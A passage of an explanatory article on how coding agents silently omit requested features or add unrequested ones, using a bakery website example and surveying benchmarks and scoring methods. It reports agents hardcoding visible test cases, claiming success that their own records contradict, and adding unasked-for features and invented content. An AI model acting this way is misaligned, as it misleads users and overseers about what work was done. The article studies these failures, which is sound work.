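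The study has only three runs for each combination of model and condition, all on the same data table. The ablation is good evidence that this failure can happen, but, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show how common it is.

The bakery agent had no tests, so its situation is closest to the runs without access to them. Like the behaviours missing from those runs, the fade-in appears only when someone uses the page. If the owner had supplied tests for the heading, the menu grid and the email link, the agent might have concentrated on those and still left out the fade-in.

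### Checks that agents choose themselves

Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs in FeatureLoop, the agent either didn't check what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, an agent might test an internal function while the live service still used the old code. Feng and colleagues don't give the same figure for successful runs, so it's unclear how much these missing checks contributed to the failures.

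The checks an agent writes from the brief can be unreliable. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. The agents' checks missed a violation in 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected correct software in 15% to 27%. An agent that overlooks the fade-in when planning may also overlook it when writing checks, because it bases both on the same reading of the brief.

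According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents tend not to notice their own mistakes but recover because error messages and test results reveal them. If an agent leaves out a requested fade-in, it gets no error message to alert it to the omission.

### Details that only show on the page

A coding agent that reads only code can't see the finished page, so it can miss problems with animation, spacing and responsive layout (layout that adapts to screen size). It can still notice when a requested feature is missing altogether. If the user asked for cards that fade in, for example, the agent can search its files for the animation code and find that there is none. Seeing the page matters more when the code exists but the animation runs too fast or starts too early.

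*AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on animation. It asked 14 models and three coding agents to recreate 124 animated web pages from short videos or still frames, along with the pages' images. Some animated components were missing from the results, and others moved along the wrong path or at the wrong speed. Like the bakery's cards, some elements appeared all at once instead of gradually.

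Every model scored lower on animation than on appearance. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, scored 0.70 to 0.88 on the four appearance measures and 0.30 to 0.45 on the four animation measures. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable because they use different formulas. The animation scores also combine missing components with badly timed ones, so they don't measure how often models left components out.

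In AnimWeb-Bench, models scored highest on pages where components only appeared or faded in, and lowest on pages where components moved around. The bakery agent could therefore probably have built the fade-in if it had tried. But the benchmark covers only animations that start when the page loads, and a fade-in on scroll is somewhat harder because the code also has to detect the scrolling. The models also worked from a video of the animation, while the bakery agent had only one line in a brief.

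A page can also look right without behaving correctly. In *VISTA*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build ten kinds of web application, mostly from written instructions combined with screenshots or design files. Of the four agents, GPT-5.5 built the pages that looked most like the designs, but their buttons, links and other controls worked least well. Claude Opus scored best for behaviour, although its pages looked less like the designs than either GPT model's.

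Neither benchmark isolates spacing or responsive layout. VISTA measures whether controls are close to their intended positions, so a badly placed button lowers the score, but the score doesn't show whether spacing was the cause. Zhang and colleagues recorded every page at 1920 by 1080 pixels, so their test wouldn't have detected it if the bakery's menu had stayed in three columns on a phone.

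## Why tests and completion reports miss both failures

The bakery agent reported that the site was complete, and the owner had little reason to doubt it. Tests, the agent's closing message or a code review could have revealed the missing fade-in and the unrequested newsletter form, but each can miss both problems.

### What a test suite leaves out

A software test performs an action and compares the result with what its author expected. A test of the bakery's email link, for example, clicks the link and checks the address. A site without the fade-in still passes if nobody writes a test for it.

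The newsletter form passes the tests because it doesn't break anything. Tests mostly check that requested things work, and the heading, the menu and the email link all work with the form on the page. To catch the form, someone would have to write a test such as "the site has one page and no forms", and people rarely write tests against features they haven't thought of.

Tests from real projects can be narrow too. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that developers write a pull request's tests to validate one specific change. The problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. Such tests can also be too strict and fail a correct solution because it differs from the original.

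Models can even write tests that require unrequested additions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for 164 short programming problems and ran the tests on solutions known to be correct. When the models worked without extended reasoning, only 36% of the correct solutions passed GPT-5.1's tests and 44% passed Claude Opus 4.8's. Extended reasoning considerably improved Opus's tests but not GPT-5.1's.

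The researchers also examined tests written by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the faulty tests expected the wrong output, while others required the program to raise an error on inputs that the specification never mentioned. If a coding agent edits its program to pass one of these error tests, it adds behavior that nobody requested, and the test makes that behavior look like a requirement.

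### Patches that pass tests but fail review

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with the judgment of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

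When maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches.

It is tempting to read this as evidence of additions and omissions, but METR didn't record scope as a reason for rejection. Maintainers chose from three main reasons:

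| Reason for rejection | What it covers | Where additions or omissions might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue correctly, or has bugs | Omissions, mixed with faulty implementations |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and breaks something | Additions, but only harmful ones |
| Code quality | The code is verbose, ignores the project's standards, or similar | Harmless additions, mixed with poor style |

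The review also left out some cases of both faults, because METR deleted stray debugging files before the maintainers saw the patches and asked them to ignore missing tests. So the study is good evidence that tests miss problems that matter to maintainers, but it doesn't show how many of those problems are about scope.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults.

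### High scores on the visible cases

An agent can also do well on the examples it sees and badly on the rest of the request. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For agents built from scratch, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit its work repeatedly for a score on those two cases. The researchers then froze the work and ran it on six hidden cases, some of which tested parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

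Eleven of the 50 runs finished development with a score of at least 90 out of 100. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of those runs, the coding agent had written the two example cases directly into the program.

A judge model gives partial credit for each hidden case, but a program that crashes, runs out of time or produces unreadable output gets zero for that case. A score of 9.9 therefore doesn't mean that the programs met about a tenth of their requirements. Across the traced runs of this type, 58% of the hidden-case executions failed in one of these ways, so much of the gap comes from failures that a user would notice at once.

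Picking the runs with the highest development scores also exaggerates the drop, because some of those runs were probably lucky. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten tasks with more time per case and an extra requirement for the delivered agent. The average score was 70.3 in development and 31.5 on the hidden cases, which is still a large gap with every task included.

The tasks that added features to existing programs are closer to the bakery's problem. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered something, at least one requested capability was absent, never used or incomplete. In one run, the agent reported that it had finished and its program passed every basic validity check, but four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every hidden case.

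In eight of ten runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the finished program still violated a requirement that the development feedback had covered as violated. The hidden cases reveal little about unrequested features because the scoring rubric comes from the requirements. Such a feature generally wouldn't lower the score unless it broke a rule or stopped something else from working.

### The agent's own report

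A coding agent writes its completion report from the same record it used to do the work, so if it left out a detail because it misread something, the same misreading can affect its tests and report.

Suppose the agent's tests and its report each miss 30% of omissions. If the misses were independent, only 9% of omissions would escape both (0.3 × 0.3). But if the same misreading of the brief always caused both misses, 30% would escape both, and the report would catch nothing that the tests missed.

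Additions are easier for an agent to report because it has a record of creating them. If its closing message lists "newsletter sign-up" among the site's features, an owner who reads that list can find out about the form and object to it, even if the message doesn't mention that nobody asked for one.

More than a fifth of the complaints from real sessions involve false reports, and in one experiment an agent described a library it had never built. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the agents' own records, including their actions, files and feedback. Claims of completion contradicted the records in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an agent's score.

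All nine of those reports claimed success. The records didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure, so an admission of failure may be more reliable than a claim of success. But a report can be wrong even if the agent's records don't contradict it. For example, if the agent never tested the fade-in, its records won't include a failed test of it.

### Why models find extras more easily than gaps

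A second model could review the work, but models are often much worse at noticing missing text than extra text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and the changed lines from pull requests.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

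F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, four of which are actually missing, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is about 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average F1, at 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests.

Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models by inserting lines instead of removing them. All three scored at least 86.2% on pull requests. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, which stands out in code. A newsletter form looks normal on a bakery site, so it would probably be harder for a model to recognise as an extra.

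Fu and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one piece of text to another, has no text to act on where a line is missing. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the marker also makes the task easier by showing where each line is missing.

In AbsenceBench, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost detail in a long brief may be especially hard for them to find. Comparing a brief with finished software may be harder still. A file-comparison program could find every missing line in AbsenceBench, but a requirement such as "cards fade in on scroll" doesn't appear word for word in the code that implements it.

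### Planted errors in answer keys

AbsenceBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, but later work has found the same weakness in other tasks. Chen and colleagues asked models to correct answer keys. Each key listed the words that can express a particular meaning, according to WordNet, a database of English words. The researchers added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right ones from others and left the rest unchanged. The model could remove words, add words or do both.

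| Model | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Unsupported words added per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also added more than five unsupported words to each key that was already correct. A software reviewer that behaved similarly might spot the missing fade-in and also ask for a blog, a newsletter and a gallery. Some of the unsupported words may have been reasonable, though, because WordNet doesn't list every synonym.

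GPT-5.1 caught 85.8% of the extras and 56.9% of the omissions, which looks much more balanced. But it also added words to 84.2% of the correct keys, so its readiness to add words could explain much of its success with omissions. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rate of needless changes from the rate of detection:

- extras: 85.8 − 65.4 = 20.4 points
- omissions: 56.9 − 84.2 = −27.3 points

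The correction is rough because any added word counts as a false alarm on a correct key, but on a key with an omission the model has to find the particular missing word.

The test used lists of words rather than software, and whether a word belongs on a list can be a matter of taste. So the researchers repeated it with a clear rule, such as "contains a double letter", and showed GPT-5.1 all 15 candidate words, so it could find omissions just by going through the list. Its corrected score was 30.3 points for extras and 9.2 for omissions, though the omissions score was not clearly different from zero.

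Chen and colleagues also reason that a reviewer can point to an extra item and ask whether it belongs, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it. Without a full list of what belongs, even a reviewer who judged every item perfectly couldn't be sure that nothing was missing.

The bakery owner has a list of the ten stated requirements, so this argument doesn't rule out checking all of them. It applies better to implied requirements, such as the viewport tag, which nobody wrote down. A review that only removes things can't fix either kind of omission. If a reviewer deleted the newsletter form and the three extra pages, everything left on the site would trace back to the brief, but the site would still meet only seven of the ten requirements.

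*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models could detect faults in clinical notes. Each judge received a transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it. The researchers measured how often a judge rated a faulty note below an otherwise identical correct one; guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

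Rewording the instructions didn't make the model detect omissions well enough to be useful. Having it list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note worked better, but the two methods that did this still found only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. This supports the idea that asking "Is anything missing?" works poorly because it gives the model nothing specific to look for.

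### What a human reviewer sees

A reviewer of the bakery site would usually start with the diff, where the newsletter form appears as a block of new code. Nothing in the diff shows that the fade-in is missing, so the reviewer has to remember that it was requested or check the brief, which pull requests rarely include.

Still, people don't necessarily share the models' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A doctor has a good idea of what a clinical note should contain, and an experienced web developer might notice a missing viewport tag. But experience wouldn't tell the developer that this owner wanted a fade-in.

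Even a visible addition can get through review. The newsletter form may be well written, and the reviewer may assume the owner requested it. In a long diff, the reviewer may not reach the form.

Reading the code can also mislead reviewers about whether the software works. In AgentSWE, a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the source code of every newly built agent. Excluding those built by the weakest coding agent, the agents that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and those that scored above zero averaged 45.8. A human reviewer might have done better, but neither a person nor a model would see a timeout just by reading the files.

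### What "silent" means

A silent omission isn't necessarily a concealed one. The bakery agent's silence about the fade-in could have several explanations:

- **Not noticing:** the agent never registered that the fade-in was missing.
- **Noticing without reporting:** the agent wrote "skip the animation for now" during the build and left this out of its closing message.
- **Making a claim known to be false:** the agent had established that the fade-in was missing and told the owner that it was there.

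Only the last of these is clearly deceptive. An agent that notices a problem but doesn't report it might be concealing it, or might have summarized its work poorly. When the problem is an addition, such as the newsletter form, the agent's record shows that it built the form, so the question is whether it noticed that nobody had asked for one.

Models sometimes acknowledge an omission and carry on. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for answers that ignore part of a question or respond to something that isn't in it. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to name explorers from Spain who had sailed around the world, and it named Ferdinand Magellan while noting that he was born in Portugal.

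Hao and colleagues found this pattern when they read faulty answers to factual questions. The models often appeared to recognise that an answer didn't fully meet the request but gave it anyway, especially when it involved someone famous. They don't report how often this happened. The models date from 2024, and none was a coding agent.

The Magellan answer isn't silent, because the reader can see the mismatch. Hao and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked models to compare three articles but supplied only two. Some answers invented the third article without saying so, while others described it as hypothetical. The bakery's /about page would be less troublesome if the agent had labelled its invented history as hypothetical.

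The owner can't tell from the finished site and the closing message whether the agent failed to notice the omission or noticed and didn't report it. If the agent claims in the message that the fade-in works, the owner can disprove this by scrolling, but the claim could still be an honest mistake. A session log is more useful, because a note such as "skip the animation for now" would show that the agent had noticed the omission at some point. The absence of such a note proves little, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its work.

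Among these studies' results, the nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE come closest to knowingly false claims. The agents' records contained evidence against what they reported, so a lack of information can't explain the errors. But an agent may lose track of a failed check by the time it writes its report, just as it can lose track of an instruction. The counts alone don't show whether the agents overlooked the evidence or disregarded it.

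An experiment could test whether agents lose track of failures by placing the same failed check either just before the closing message or much earlier in the session. If agents disclosed only the recent failures, they probably lost track of the earlier ones. If they claimed success immediately after recording a failure, it would be much harder to believe that they had overlooked it.

Asking the agent afterwards is weaker evidence. If the owner asks "Did you build the fade-in?" the agent can search its files and find that it didn't. A correct answer shows that the agent can find the omission once someone names it, but not that it had already noticed it.

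## How to count omissions and additions in a finished build

To count what an agent left out and what it added, check that the build meets each requirement and that each feature in the build traces back to the request, as in requirements traceability. Most published benchmarks only do the first check.

### The procedure

1. Split the request into requirements before looking at the build.
2. Mark the examples and write down the implied requirements.
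3. Check each requirement with a test, in a browser or by reading the code.
4. List what the agent delivered, including routes, components, files and dependencies.
5. Trace each delivered item back to the request.
6. Give the doubtful cases to a second judge.

The first two steps come before anyone opens the site because seeing the build can influence how people read the brief. Someone who has already seen an /about page may assume the owner asked for one. This is also the best time to ask the owner about the three sample addresses if their status is unclear.

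The list should pair each implied requirement with the stated requirement that would fail without it. For example, it should pair the viewport tag with the one-column rule.

The right check depends on the requirement. A short script can compare the heading with the brief, and reading the stylesheet shows whether it limits the text width. Checking the fade-in takes a browser and some care, because a screenshot taken after scrolling looks the same whether the cards faded in or were there all along.

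Two agents may also build the same effect in different ways. *LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping the criteria the same for every model that answers a request, while an evaluating agent adapts the checks to each site. For the bakery, the criterion would stay "cards fade in on scroll", and the evaluator would work out which elements to watch.

The judge marks each requirement as met, faulty or absent (an omission).

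To list the delivered items, the judge can compare the project with its starting state, read the list of installed packages and follow every link on the site. This works well for new features, but excess edit distance is usually a better measure for changes inside existing code.

The judge should classify each delivered item by whether it traces to a stated requirement, an implied one, or neither. The judge should also note which omissions and additions the agent did not disclose.

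The second judge should decide without seeing the first judge's verdict. Giving the second judge a few cases that the first found easy also helps, because otherwise nobody will catch the mistakes the first judge made confidently.

### Recall and precision

The two counts give two scores:

requirement recall = requirements met ÷ all requirements

requirement precision = delivered items that trace back to the request ÷ all delivered items

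Suppose three agents build the bakery site from the same ten requirements. Agent A is the one from the original example. Agent B meets every requirement but adds eight things, while Agent C misses the same three details as A but adds nothing. As before, F1 combines the two scores into one number.

| Agent | Requirements met | Additions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 4 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/11 = 0.64 | 0.67 |
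| B | 10 of 10 | 8 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/18 = 0.56 | 0.71 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 0 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.82 |

A requested item that is built incorrectly counts toward precision but not recall. If Agent A had built the button transition but made it last 300 milliseconds, its recall would still be 0.70, because the brief requires 200. But the brief did ask for a transition, so precision would rise to 8/12, or 0.67.

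Precision also means little on its own. An agent that builds only the heading has a precision of 1.00, and precision is undefined for an agent that builds nothing, because the formula divides by zero.

### What each mistake costs

F1 puts Agent C first, but the owner may not agree. Suppose each omission costs the owner three units of trouble and each addition costs one:

- Agent A: 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 13
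- Agent B: 0 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 8
- Agent C: 3 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 9

Agent B is the best choice if each omission counts as three points and each addition as one. If those weights are reversed, the totals are 15 for A, 24 for B and 3 for C, so C is the best choice.

B has three fewer omissions than C but eight more additions, so the two are equally good when an omission is about 2.7 times as bad as an addition. Above that ratio B is better, and below it C is. Agent A is never the best, because it has the same omissions as C and four more additions.

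The right weighting of omissions against additions depends on the user. A site owner who can't read code may never discover that the text width is wrong, so each omission could stay on the site for years. A developer at a bank may fix omissions easily but need security approval for every new form. Individual omissions and additions also vary in how much trouble they cause.

No single weighting of omissions against additions suits everyone, so a benchmark should publish both counts. A reader who sees "7 of 10 requirements met, 4 additions" can apply their own weighting, but they can't recover those counts from an F1 score of 0.67.

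### How large an item is

Both scores depend on what counts as one item, so the same site can get different scores. The newsletter form in Agent A's site could be one addition, or three if the judge counts the email field, the "Subscribe" button and the thank-you message separately. With three, Agent A's precision falls from 7/11 to 7/13, or 0.54. If the judge instead groups the three extra pages as one addition, precision rises to 7/9, or 0.78.

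Splitting requirements can change recall as well. If the opening hours become seven requirements, one for each day, the brief has 16 requirements and Agent A meets 13 of them. Its recall rises to 0.81 and its precision to 13/17, or 0.76, only because the opening hours, which are easy to get right, now count seven times.

Merging requirements can hide an omission. A checklist that combines the fade-in and the button transition into "the animations work" has nine items. Agent A misses two of them, so its recall becomes 7/9, or 0.78.

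The number of files in a build is a poor measure of how many unrequested features it contains, although a program can count them. A single setup command for a web framework may create dozens of files, and one long file may contain four unrequested features.

A reasonable rule is to count something as one item if the user could accept or reject it on its own. A blog and a newsletter are separate items because the user might keep the blog and delete the newsletter, but a "Subscribe" button and its email field are one item because the user would be unlikely to keep the button without the field. Some cases will still be arguable. For a comparison, it matters most that the judge applies the same rule to requirements and additions, and to every agent.

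### When judges disagree about an implied requirement

The scores so far cover only the ten stated requirements. If a benchmark also counts implied requirements, one disputed item can change both scores, and in opposite directions for different agents.

Suppose a judge decides that the navigation bar has to lead to an "About" page. The page is then an implied requirement, which brings the total to 11. Agent A built the page, so it now meets 8 of the 11 requirements, and 8 of its 11 delivered items trace back to the request. Its recall and precision both become 0.73. Agent C, which followed the brief more closely, now has a recall of 7/11, or 0.64.

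If the judge accepts all three extra pages, the ranking changes:

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pages are additions | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| C, pages are additions | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A, pages are implied | 10/13 = 0.77 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 0.83 |
| C, pages are implied | 7/13 = 0.54 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.70 |

The case for accepting these pages is weak, but real briefs are often less clear, and a benchmark's ranking may then depend on a few decisions about what to accept. Its designers can score implied requirements separately and list the disputed ones, so that readers can see how these decisions affect the result.

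### What existing benchmarks count

Four recent benchmarks use lists of requirements or something similar. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow instructions from several sources at once. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about order and priority. *WebRISE* (2026) tests web pages in a browser. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents that test websites rather than build them.

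| Benchmark | What it checks | Best result | Does an addition lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 7,098 yes/no items | 85.6% of items, and every item in 28.1% of runs | Only if a written rule forbids it |
| ANCHOR | 2,836 constraints and 600 relations between them | 70.1% of constraints, and every item in 19.0% of tasks | Only if it breaks a stated limit |
| WebRISE | 5,271 requirements | 66.3% of requirements | No |
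| WebTestBench | Checklists and bug reports written by testing agents | 66.0% of the human checklist covered; best F1 for finding bugs 26.4% | No |

None of these benchmarks would lower an agent's score for adding the bakery's newsletter form unless the brief or another instruction prohibited it or the form broke something else.

### Yes/no checklists

OctoBench has 217 tasks, with an average of about 33 checklist items each. The items come from seven sources: the system prompt, reminders that the harness inserts, the user's messages, context files, skill files (instructions for a particular kind of job), saved memory, and tool definitions. Agents ran in Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Judge models then read the logs and marked each item as passed or failed.

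About 79% of the items test whether the agent followed a format, style or policy, and only 14% test whether it made the requested code changes. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents follow standing rules more than whether they leave out features. It has no category for unrequested work, although a check on dependency policy, for example, could catch an unapproved package.

The eight models passed between 80% and 86% of the items on average, but they passed every item in only 10% to 28% of runs. If each of 33 items had an independent 85.6% chance of passing, an agent would pass them all in less than 1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 passed them all in 28.1% of runs, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the runs.

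All-or-nothing scores depend on the length of the list, so ANCHOR's 19.0%, with about ten items per task, isn't directly comparable with OctoBench's 28.1%.

Instructions from several sources can also contradict each other, so a scorer has to decide which one counts. Ding and colleagues kept contradictions out of the main benchmark and studied them in 32 extra tasks. When the user's instructions contradicted a context file, every model followed the user in at least two-thirds of cases. When they contradicted the system prompt, the models differed, with Gemini 3 Pro following the user in 39.6% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 64.0%.

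### Order and priority

Some requirements depend on each other, so ANCHOR links single constraints with three kinds of relation:

- **AND:** the agent must satisfy both constraints.
- **THEN:** it must satisfy both in the right order, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it.
- **PRIORITY:** the constraints conflict, and it must satisfy the more important one.

The finished files usually don't show what the agent did first, so ANCHOR's judges also use the session log. Fixed rules handle simple questions, such as whether the agent changed a file outside a given folder, and a judge model handles the rest.

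Agents had the most trouble with order. On average, they satisfied 46.7% of the THEN relations, 58.1% of the AND relations and 64.0% of the PRIORITY relations. ANCHOR notes that order is also hard to judge, so some of the failures on THEN may be the judge's mistakes.

An agent can do exactly what the user wanted and still fail an item. Suppose the bakery owner bans JavaScript but says that the fade-in matters more if the two conflict. An agent that uses JavaScript for the fade-in passes the PRIORITY item but fails the separate item that bans JavaScript, so the task can't count as fully compliant.

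ANCHOR comes closest of the four to counting additions. It has 518 constraints on what the agent may change, such as "only modify files under common/crypto/", and agents followed about two-thirds of them. An agent that fixes a bug but also tidies a neighbouring module can lose points. But 84 of the 358 tasks have no constraint of this kind. Stating the scope can also make agents overstep less, so the result may not apply to requests that don't state limits.

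Errors in the checklist matter too. Five engineers reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible. An infeasible constraint might confine edits to a folder that doesn't contain the relevant code. If these errors were spread randomly across tasks with about eight constraints each, nearly 40% of tasks would have at least one infeasible constraint. No agent could fully comply with those tasks. The real share is probably lower if the errors cluster, but the 19.0% may still partly reflect a limit of the benchmark.

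### States, transitions and unstated requirements

WebRISE describes a web page as a set of states and the transitions between them. In a shopping cart, for example, unticking the only selected item is a transition to a state with nothing selected, where the total should be zero and the checkout button should not work. A browser agent performs the action on each generated page, and a judge model checks the page's structure and compares screenshots taken before and after.

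Some checks can be made on the final page, but the bakery's fade-in has to be checked as it happens, because the final page looks the same with or without it.

The 442 tasks contain 5,495 transitions, 2,276 explicit requirements and 2,995 implicit ones. A requirement counts as met only if all its checks pass. Fourteen models each wrote complete pages from text, sketches, images or videos, without a coding agent's harness. With text alone, they met an average of 56.4% of the explicit requirements and 43.0% of the implicit ones. Showing them a video of the page in use raised these figures to 61.3% and 53.6%.

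Reporting explicit and implicit requirements separately is a strength of WebRISE, because more than half of its requirements are implicit and some are open to dispute. Few people would dispute that a cart total should update, but the need for a loading message is less certain, since many pages work well without one. By the strict test for implied requirements, some of WebRISE's implicit requirements would probably be additions, so a model may earn points for work that another judge would count against it. WebRISE acknowledges that most of its contributors come from one region, whose conventions shape the benchmark's requirements.

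WebRISE also offers some evidence on whether failures are omissions or faulty implementations. A transition is "blocked" if the browser agent can't complete the action, typically because a control is missing, hidden or broken. It "fails" if the agent completes the action but gets the wrong result. In an analysis of the failures of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, faulty behaviour was a bigger problem than missing controls. The largest group was errors in state and logic, where the page accepted the action but didn't update correctly.

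Extra features on a page don't lower any part of WebRISE's functional score, so a model could add a newsletter form to every page and keep the same score.

### Whether a model can write the checklist

Splitting a request into checklist items by hand is slow, so it would help if a model could do it. Kong and colleagues tested this on 100 web applications built with Lovable, a service that creates websites from written instructions. People wrote a "gold" checklist for each application and recorded which items passed. Testing agents then had to write their own checklist from the instruction and use it to find the bugs.

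The agents' checklists covered 60% to 66% of the gold items. They covered most of the basic functions but only 40% to 54% of the logical constraints, such as a rule that two people can't book the same room at the same time. A checklist written by a model is therefore likely to omit the unstated requirements that people also tend to forget.

The coverage figures may be slightly unfair to the agents, because the human annotators adjusted their checklists after using the finished applications, whereas the agents wrote theirs from the instruction alone. Adjusting the checklists is sensible when a benchmark evaluates testers, since the items need to match the actual site. A benchmark for builders shouldn't do this, because an added feature could then be listed as if someone had requested it.

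Running the checks was much harder than writing them. The best agent on this measure, GPT-5.1, found about a third of the real bugs, and only 25.8% of the bugs it reported were real.

The scoring ignores any item in an agent's checklist that matches nothing in the gold checklist, so an agent loses no points for inventing requirements. Other benchmarks likewise don't penalize invented features.

### A measure that works in both directions

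*Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026), a study of acceptance criteria, uses two scores much like recall and precision. In the study, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned 107 software requirements into scenarios in Gherkin, a format in which each scenario states a starting situation, an action and an expected result.

The requirement coverage rate is the share of requirements that match at least one scenario, similar to recall. The spurious scenario rate is the share of scenarios that match no requirement, which is 1 minus precision. The study scores written scenarios, not finished software, but reviewers can also ask what share of the requirements a build covers and what share of its features match no requirement.

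The difficult part is deciding what matches. The researchers used two automatic methods to do this. One, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare words. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

| System and matching method | Requirements covered | Spurious scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped scenarios, word matching | 72.0% | 33.0% |
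| Grouped scenarios, embeddings | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple prompt, word matching | 76.0% | 4.1% |
| Simple prompt, embeddings | 92.9% | 0.0% |

The first system grouped related requirements and described them in broader terms. Word matching found no source for a third of its scenarios, giving a precision of 67%, while embeddings found none for a tenth, giving 90%. For a police record system, the spurious rate was 67.6% with word matching and 20.6% with embeddings.

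Siddeeq and colleagues conclude that word matching misses scenarios that paraphrase a requirement, which also explains the lower coverage. This is very plausible, because the simple prompt produced scenarios that repeated the requirements' wording, and its spurious rate hardly changed between methods.

The embeddings could still be wrong, however. Their result depends on a chosen similarity threshold, and a lower one would match even more scenarios. Some of the unmatched scenarios may also be genuine additions, since the first system's prompt required at least one error or edge case for every group of requirements. A person would have to read the unmatched scenarios to settle this.

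Word matching could easily mistake requested features on the bakery site for spurious ones, and spurious features for requested ones. The requirement "Reveal dishes as the visitor moves down the page" shares almost no words with "cards fade in on scroll", so a matcher could mark the fade-in as spurious. The newsletter form and the requirement for an email link both contain the word "email", so the matcher might mark the form as requested.

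### How far to trust a judge model

Three of the benchmarks compared their judge models with people. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In OctoBench's comparison, the judge had passed half of the items and failed the other half, so guessing would agree with a person about half the time. The judge agreed with a person 81.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, that agreement is (0.815 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.63.

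| Benchmark | Judge and people, κ | People with each other, κ |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ANCHOR | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| WebRISE | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The judges are useful but less consistent than a second person would be. In ANCHOR, agreement was 0.86 on items that a simple rule can check and 0.69 on order and priority.

ANCHOR's errors also tend to be lenient. The largest group of disagreements with the engineers, 41.2%, involved items for which the log showed only part of what was required, and the judge tended to pass them. Another 26.7% involved actions in the wrong order. In 19.4%, the agent had acknowledged a requirement in its final report without acting on it, and the judge was again more lenient than the engineers. A judge like this would undercount omissions, particularly when the agent's report is confidently worded. Using smaller items should help with partial evidence,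 and hiding the final report from the judge should help with requirements the agent only acknowledged.

Even modest error rates can distort a comparison. Suppose agent A's true recall is 0.70 and agent B's is 1.00, and a judge wrongly fails 10% of the requirements an agent met and wrongly passes 20% of those it missed. A's measured recall would average 0.69, because the errors nearly cancel out, but B's would average 0.90. The gap between them would shrink from 0.30 to 0.21.

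The judge's errors distort an all-or-nothing score more. If they were independent, Agent B would get a perfect score only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though it meets every requirement.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. OctoBench averaged the verdicts of three models from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every item in 25.9% of runs when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and in 31.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. But no tested model moved more than one place in the ranking when the judge changed, so the rankings may be more trustworthy than the percentages.

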